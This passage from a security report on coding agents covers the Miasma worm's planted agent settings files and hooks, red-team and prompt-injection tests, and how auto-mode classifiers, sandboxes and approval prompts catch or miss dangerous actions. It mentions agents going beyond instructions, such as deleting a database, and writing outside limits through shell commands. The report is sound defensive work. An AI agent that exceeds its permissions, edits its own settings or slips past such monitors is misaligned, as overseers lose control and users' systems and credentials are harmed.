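Excessive agency's move from sixth in 2025 to third in 2026 shows that practitioners now worry about it more, and that a large but untidy record gives them some support. It does not show that excessive agency became more common, because the ranking method also changed. The 2025 list was based on votes alone.

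For coding agents, the fall of output handling means even less, because OWASP covers them mainly in its separate list for agentic applications.

### Attacks on real projects

Most of the settings-file attacks described so far are ones that researchers staged in repositories they built for testing. Such tests can measure how often an attack succeeds, but not how often anyone attempts it.

Criminals have also used configuration files. The clearest case is Miasma, a worm (malware that spreads by copying itself) that appeared in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, Miasma developed from an earlier worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, after TeamPCP, the group behind Mini Shai-Hulud, published the code.

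The Miasma worm first reached Red Hat's cloud packages through an employee's GitHub account and published 32 malicious package versions, according to ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks*. It used stolen credentials to publish through the normal channel, so the packages carried valid certificates of origin and looked like routine updates. It did not exploit a flaw in GitHub or in npm, the registry that distributes the packages.

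GitHub then disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in which the attackers had planted malware aimed at coding agents (Constantin, 2026, *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*, The Next Web). According to TechRadar, the attackers apparently reused credentials stolen in May, which Microsoft hadn't replaced. Forty-nine of the repositories belonged to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Other companies' automated builds broke when one of the repositories they depended on went offline.

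*Config Files That Run Code*, by the security company SafeDep, describes how the worm started on a developer's machine. It reports 121 affected repositories and examines one change to a popular open-source project. The change was titled as a routine dependency update and added six files. Five were small configuration files that served only to start the sixth, which stole passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm. Across the campaign, the attackers used configuration files for seven tools: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers.

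SafeDep notes that in most cases, users had to accept a one-time trust prompt before opening the folder would run the program. The prompt would protect someone new to the project who declined it, but it would do less for the project's own maintainers, who had probably trusted the folder long before the worm's files arrived.

The worm also targeted the settings that the repository study couldn't cover. Tenable reports that Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma search the developer's home directory for coding agents' settings files, as part of a technique that inserts a start-up hook. A hook in the user settings file runs in every project the developer opens afterwards, including projects the worm never touched.

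It is unclear how many people this harmed. Microsoft told reporters that it had notified a "small number" of customers who might have downloaded affected content. TechRadar says it is safe to assume that tens of thousands of customers were affected, but gives no basis for the figure. The counts of 73 and 121 refer to repositories, not infected machines. The attackers also used package managers' files, so the worm could have run on the machine of someone who had never installed a coding agent.

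Miasma is strong evidence that attackers see agents' settings files as a way in, but weak evidence about broad allow rules, because the allow list doesn't apply to hooks. None of the six categories Kapner and colleagues reported would flag a hook for starting a hostile program. Their category of unpinned packages is more relevant, because a project that names a package without a version could have installed one of the 32 malicious releases as an ordinary update.

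The worm also needed no mistake from a model. There is much less public evidence of attacks that pass through a model's output. Microsoft has seen outsiders attempt them on public repositories, but the malicious page that one bot proposed seems to have come from a trial run. The best-documented loss from an over-broad permission is still the deletion of PocketOS's database, which involved no attacker.

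## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson set three requirements for a reference monitor, the mechanism that checks whether a program may use a file or another resource. It must check every access, the programs it controls must be unable to change it, and it must be small and simple enough to verify that it works.

*Ring-0 by Default* applies these three criteria to defences for coding agents. A rule in the prompt fails all three, because the model may ignore it, hostile text in the same context can override it, and nobody can verify in advance how the model will respond. Hooks that intercept tool calls meet the first two and partly meet the third. A sandbox on the host meets all three.

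These grades assume that a check covers every way to perform an action, but in deployed products it often covers only one tool. In scripted tests, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder even with permission checks bypassed, but a shell command wrote to the same place. With a real model in control and no attacker involved, the agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, including four in which the file tool had first refused. The web tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which server they contact, but shell commands reached an internal server in both products and in Codex.

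The second criterion can fail too. In bypass mode, all three agents could edit their own settings files, and Gemini CLI could also do so in the mode that accepts edits. The researchers showed that the files were writable, but did not show that the harness would apply the changes.

### Fewer permissions for each task

The direct remedy for excessive agency is least privilege, which means giving each task only the permissions it needs. Tasks in the same project might need different permissions.

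| Task | Files the agent may change | Commands | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling in the documentation | The documentation folder | None | None |
| Fix a failing test | The project folder | Build and test | None |
| Publish a release | The version file and change log | The release script | A token that can publish this one package |

Outside services can enforce limits on credentials better than the harness can. A cloud provider checks the token on every request, whether the request comes from a shell command, a script or an MCP server, and the agent can't edit the provider's software. If PocketOS's token had covered only the web domains it was meant for, the provider would have refused to delete the volume.

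A narrow token helps little if the agent can find a broader one in another file or process. Someone also has to predict what each task will need and create a token for it. In the GitInject tests, restricting the agent's tools also broke a legitimate review task.

For the task in the second row of the table, an allow list with only the build and test commands still lets the agent do nearly anything the user's account can do, because tests run code that the agent may have just written. The limits for that task have to apply to the running program as well as the command that starts it.

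### Settings that can only tighten

Claude Code combines allow lists from different scopes, so each extra settings file can widen what the agent may do. A harness could instead allow inherited settings only to restrict the agent's permissions. Intersecting the allow lists would be too strict, since it left no commands allowed in the earlier five-command example.

A more workable design would separate grants from limits. Suppose each scope i can grant a set of tool calls Aᵢ, deny a set Dᵢ, and set a limit Cᵢ on what any scope may grant. A scope that sets no limit permits everything. Then

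effective permissions = ((A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ) − (D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ)

If the example project limited the commands that can run without approval to `npm test`, `npm run lint` and `npm install`, the developer's permission for `git commit` would no longer apply, and no other file could restore it. This would leave three such commands instead of four.

Some current settings work this way. Codex administrators can set limits that the other layers must respect. In Claude Code, any settings file can turn off `bypassPermissions` or auto mode. But Claude Code combines sandbox path lists, so if an organisation permits writes to one folder and a developer adds another, sandboxed commands can write to both, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* (May 2026).

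Limits alone don't stop a hostile repository from adding grants. To prevent that, the harness would have to accept only limits and denials from a repository, and teams would lose the convenience of a shared allow list. Narrowing also can't stop injected text from misusing the remaining permissions, and it means that a release agent that can't edit code can't start a fixer subagent that can, as described earlier.

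### Policy from the organisation

A company can impose limits without the cooperation of each project or developer. A short example policy file in Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* blocks reads of a project's `.env` file and `secrets` folder, turns off `bypassPermissions`, and makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from user, project and local files. Under this policy, neither a cloned repository nor saved approvals can add a permission.

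The policy controls only Claude Code, so a developer can still use another agent. A developer with administrator rights can also edit the policy file on their own machine, so companies use device-management software to reinstall it regularly.

When a company delivers policy in several ways, Claude Code normally uses the highest-ranked source and ignores most of the others without warning. An administrator who sets one rule in Anthropic's online console and another in a file on each laptop might therefore wrongly assume that both apply. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can choose to combine the sources, and Claude Code then uses the strictest value for settings that act as locks. The `/status` command lists the sources in use and those that Claude Code skipped.

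Mistakes in a policy can make it either stricter or weaker. If the list of permitted MCP servers is invalid, Claude Code blocks every MCP server until someone corrects it. If the minimum version number is invalid, Claude Code ignores it, so that a typo can't stop the program from starting across the company. Claude Code applies none of the settings in a policy file that isn't valid JSON.

Strict policy can also block legitimate work. Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app, uses allow rules to give each session access to the folders a user has connected. If a company accepts only its own rules, sessions lose this access. In a session set to ask before edits, Cowork can't show the prompt and reports each write as blocked until an administrator adds the folders to the policy.

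### Sandboxes with network limits

In a sandbox, the operating system applies the same limits to every program that a shell command starts, so a command can't avoid them by using a different program. By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can write only to the working folder and can contact only approved sites, through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. They can still read almost the whole computer, including SSH keys, unless someone denies access to those files.

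Protecting secrets therefore depends mostly on the network limit, which has weaknesses. The proxy checks the name of the requested site but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so Anthropic warns that a program might disguise its real destination. Approving a broad site such as `github.com` also gives an attacker somewhere to send stolen data. Organisations that need stronger protection can supply their own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but they have to run it themselves.

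Commands can also end up running outside the sandbox:

- If the sandbox can't start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` makes this an error instead.
- If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model can request to run it outside, subject to the usual permission checks. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false removes this option.
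- Docker, a common tool for running software in containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox. Developers who need it have to exclude it, and its commands then run with the user's normal access.

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends putting the whole Claude Code process inside a boundary for unattended work, because the built-in sandbox does not cover file tools, hooks or MCP servers. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, still in beta, can isolate the whole process without a container. It also blocks writes to some dangerous files by default, including the project's `.mcp.json` and Git hooks.

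Claude Code needs to write to its own configuration folder, so users have to deny access to the settings in that folder themselves. Otherwise, a sandboxed session could save a hook or an MCP server that runs outside the sandbox at the next launch.

### Disposable machines without lasting credentials

An agent can also work in a container or virtual machine that is created for one task and then deleted, which removes any changed settings, planted notes and start-up hooks. A virtual machine separates the agent from the host more strongly than a container does, because it has its own operating system kernel.

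Disposing of the machine after use doesn't protect valuable secrets it holds while running. GitHub's runners are temporary too, but the attacks on build servers succeeded because those runners held useful tokens. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token and issues limited credentials for repository access inside the machine. A hijacked agent can misuse the limited credentials, but it can't copy the original token.

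Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can leak whatever it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can modify its code. The agent's work still has to leave the machine, so someone has to review its changes before merging or running them.

Anthropic rates the setup effort as high for a virtual machine that a team runs itself, medium for a ready-made development container, and none for its own cloud sessions, which require a subscription. A developer may also lose access to local databases and tools, and reconnecting them can bring back the credentials that the separate machine was meant to exclude.

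### Reviewing settings like code

Teams can require a second person to approve changes to agent settings, MCP server lists, hooks, instruction files and editor tasks. GitHub lets maintainers name owners for particular files and require their approval before anyone merges a change. This adds little work because most projects rarely change these files.

Reviewers need to know what a rule means in the harness that applies it. Even the Red Hat researchers' scanner treated harmless `find` rules as permission to run anything. Reviewers also need to read the changes before switching to the branch, since the Immersive Labs demonstration showed that reading them afterwards can be too late.

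Review before merging doesn't protect a build-server agent that loads instruction files from an unmerged pull request. The workflow should take those files from the approved branch. Review also doesn't cover user files, which stay on developers' machines, or stop an attacker whose stolen maintainer credentials allow pushing without approval. The Miasma attackers used stolen credentials, so a review rule would have mattered only if the repositories enforced it for everyone.

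### When people approve everything

A person answering an approval prompt can, in principle, catch problems that fixed rules miss, because they know what the task was meant to achieve. But people pay less attention as prompts accumulate.

Anthropic tested approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, it replaced one prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real developers might be more careful.

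Usage data also suggest that many people avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode, and as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python that can run almost anything, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule.

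These figures cover developers' personal settings, which the study of public repositories could not include. Broad permissions appear to be much more common in personal settings. Even if a project's shared settings file is careful, most of its developers may therefore have personal files that allow far more.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People might therefore review requests more carefully if there were fewer, larger ones, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because it is dangerous.

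The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, concludes that human oversight isn't enough, and it doubts that a tired or hurried developer can intervene meaningfully. It advises against using agents that read untrusted data and can run arbitrary code. Following that advice would rule out most uses of a coding agent on other people's code.

### A classifier in place of the developer

In auto mode, the classifier decides whether an action goes ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps as they worked at launch.

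1. A separate check scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and command output. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the check adds a warning to the context.
2. When the model requests an action, the harness first applies the permission rules. Read-only tools and edits inside the project normally go ahead without further review.
3. For other actions, the classifier makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking.
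4. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier considers the action again with more reasoning and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Hostile text on a web page therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent's explanations can't lead it to approve a bad action. However, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a value in a command came from.

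While auto mode is on, Claude Code also ignores allow rules, including inherited ones, that would let the agent run any code, such as a rule allowing every Python command. Commands matching those rules would otherwise bypass the classifier. Narrower rules still apply, and Anthropic acknowledges that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete.

A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user to take over. A headless run stops instead, because no user is present.

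#### How often it is right

At launch, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history.

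Anthropic then spent several months comparing auto mode with manual approval. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because a model graded the harm and people may use the two modes for different work.

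Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened it in response, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

The strongest published result comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and the results were the same for Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its own automated reviewer, followed 5.83% of the attacks.

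The test is limited evidence of how well the classifier works. With permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it means about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the models stopped nearly all the attacks without the classifier. Trajectory Labs also optimised the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who targeted Opus 5 might do better.

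Zero successes in 720 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But repeated attempts at the same scenario are probably similar, and counting each scenario only once raises the upper limit to about 4%.

*Ring-0 by Default* tested how such reviewers behave when something breaks, for example when the reviewing model returns an error or an empty reply. Claude Code's classifier and Codex's reviewer blocked the action in all ten combinations of reviewer and failure, taking one to three minutes to do so. The researchers didn't try to trick either reviewer into approving something harmful, but they point out that a reviewer outside the agent still depends on the agent's text, because the agent writes the action that the reviewer judges.

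#### The decision to make it the default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, although people who had already chosen another mode could keep it. Enterprise customers and developers using Anthropic's API still had to turn it on, but Anthropic planned to make it the default for them too. In October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps.

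Anthropic mainly argues that, without auto mode, developers would realistically approve nearly everything rather than read each command carefully. It also wants agents to work for longer without interruption. Users at business customers that adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests, though the teams that chose to adopt it may differ from others. The classifier uses extra tokens, which Anthropic stopped charging to subscribers.

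The AI Now Institute and the security researcher Johann Rehberger nevertheless got coding agents with automated approval to run an attacker's code. The institute tested models older than Opus 5 and published its result on 8 July, before the August figures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. Rehberger used Opus 5.

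The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. By his account, the company regards auto mode as a convenience with a best-effort classifier that can't guarantee security. That matches Anthropic's documentation, which describes the classifier as a control on individual actions and recommends adding an isolation boundary for unattended runs. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

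The evidence supports replacing habitual approval with auto mode, but not treating the classifier as a reason to remove a sandbox or keep powerful credentials on the machine.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Most of these defences let the model read untrusted text and then limit the damage. Another approach prevents that text from determining the agent's actions. The best-known design is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025).

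CaMeL uses two models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. The first model reads the user's request and writes a short plan in code, without seeing web pages, emails or other tool results. The second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, but it has no tools. The interpreter runs the plan and tracks where each value came from and who may receive it.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find a library's latest version on its website and record it in the project's change log. The first model might write a plan like this:

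```
page = fetch(release_page)
version = extract(page, "latest version number")
append("CHANGELOG.md", "Updated to " + version)
```

Only the second model reads the page. A hostile instruction on the page could make that model return the wrong version number, but it couldn't add a fourth line to the plan.

Fixing the steps in advance doesn't protect the values they use. If the plan emailed the change log to an address from the same page, an attacker could substitute their own address without changing any step. The interpreter therefore checks each value's origin against a policy before it makes a tool call. A policy could block emails to addresses that came from untrusted pages, or require the user's approval for them.

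#### The cost of the guarantee

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing email and making bank transfers, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task. Someone also has to write the policies, and if they often require approval, users may go back to approving everything.

Even with this guarantee, the second model can produce a false summary, and an attacker may be able to learn private information indirectly, for example by observing how many times a step repeats.

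*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes all the possible branches of a task before the agent sees anything untrusted. This design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of desktop tasks. The researchers also found that an attacker could alter what appeared on the screen to push the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

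With CaMeL, coding agents would probably lose more than the seven percentage points it lost on AgentDojo. An agent fixing a failing test can't plan the repair before it reads the error message and the source code. CaMeL's second model could write the repair as a value, but running the tests would then execute code written by a model that had read untrusted text, so the agent would still need a sandbox.

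The design is better suited to tasks whose steps are known in advance, such as labelling an issue. Split workflows achieve something similar for these tasks with ordinary build-server features.

### The Agent Control Standard

Companies that use several agents currently have to write their controls separately for each one. The Agent Control Standard aims to give every agent platform the same places to attach a policy check. It is a specification that platforms have to adopt, so it blocks nothing by itself.

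Under the Agent Control Standard, the platform calls a hook when an agent receives input, calls a tool, saves a memory, runs code or starts a subagent. A policy program then allows, denies or modifies the action before it takes effect. According to the May 2026 launch announcement, the standard also covers activity records and inventories of the components that agents use.

OWASP announced in September 2026 that the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* had joined its work on AI security. The OWASP GenAI Security Project describes the standard's aim as controls that are portable between agent frameworks. People at the security company Zenity were coordinating the project at its launch, and Pillar Security, another founding contributor, says it had a role in version 0.1.0. Both companies sell security products for agents, but the specification is free and open source.

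The standard is at an early stage for coding agents. At launch, contributors were still extending it to cover file edits and commands in development tools. Neither the launch announcement nor OWASP's announcement lists a coding agent that has adopted it.

A common hook also has the same weakness under Anderson's first criterion. If a platform calls the hook when the model requests a shell command, the policy program can check the command but not necessarily everything the resulting program does. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, part of its toolkit for governing agents, is a separate specification with the same initials.

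### Matching the defences to the two mechanisms

| Defence | Effect on model output injection | Effect on configuration inheritance | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output checks | Stop text from breaking out of its place in a command | None | Can't judge a valid but harmful command |
| Least privilege | Limits the damage | Leaves fewer broad permissions to inherit | Someone has to define each task's needs |
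| Narrowing-only settings | Limit the damage | Stop one scope from widening another's limits | Can break delegation and shared allow lists |
| Organisation policy | Blocks selected actions | Can override or ignore lower scopes | Exceptions need an administrator |
| Protected settings paths | Stop the file tools from changing settings unnoticed | Keep injected changes out of later sessions | Shell commands need a separate control |
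| Sandbox with network limits | Limits what a hijacked command can reach | Holds when allow rules are too broad, unless settings widen the sandbox too | Some tools don't work inside it |
| Disposable machine without lasting credentials | Leaves less to steal and removes later traces | Leaves personal settings behind, but may load the project's | Set-up effort and lost local access |
| Split workflow | Separates untrusted text from powerful credentials | Works only if the jobs share no settings files | Suits short answers better than code |
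| Review of settings | Little direct effect | Catches bad shared settings before merging | Misses personal files |
| Human approval | Can catch a harmful command | Doesn't cover actions that settings already allow | Attention falls as prompts accumulate |
| Classifier | Blocks most, but not all, dangerous actions | Auto mode sets aside the broadest allow rules | Misses some actions and uses extra tokens |
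| CaMeL | Stops untrusted text from choosing the steps | No direct effect | Fewer completed tasks, and a poor fit for open-ended coding |
| Agent Control Standard | Gives policy checks a common place to run | Could apply one policy across several agents | Still early for coding agents |
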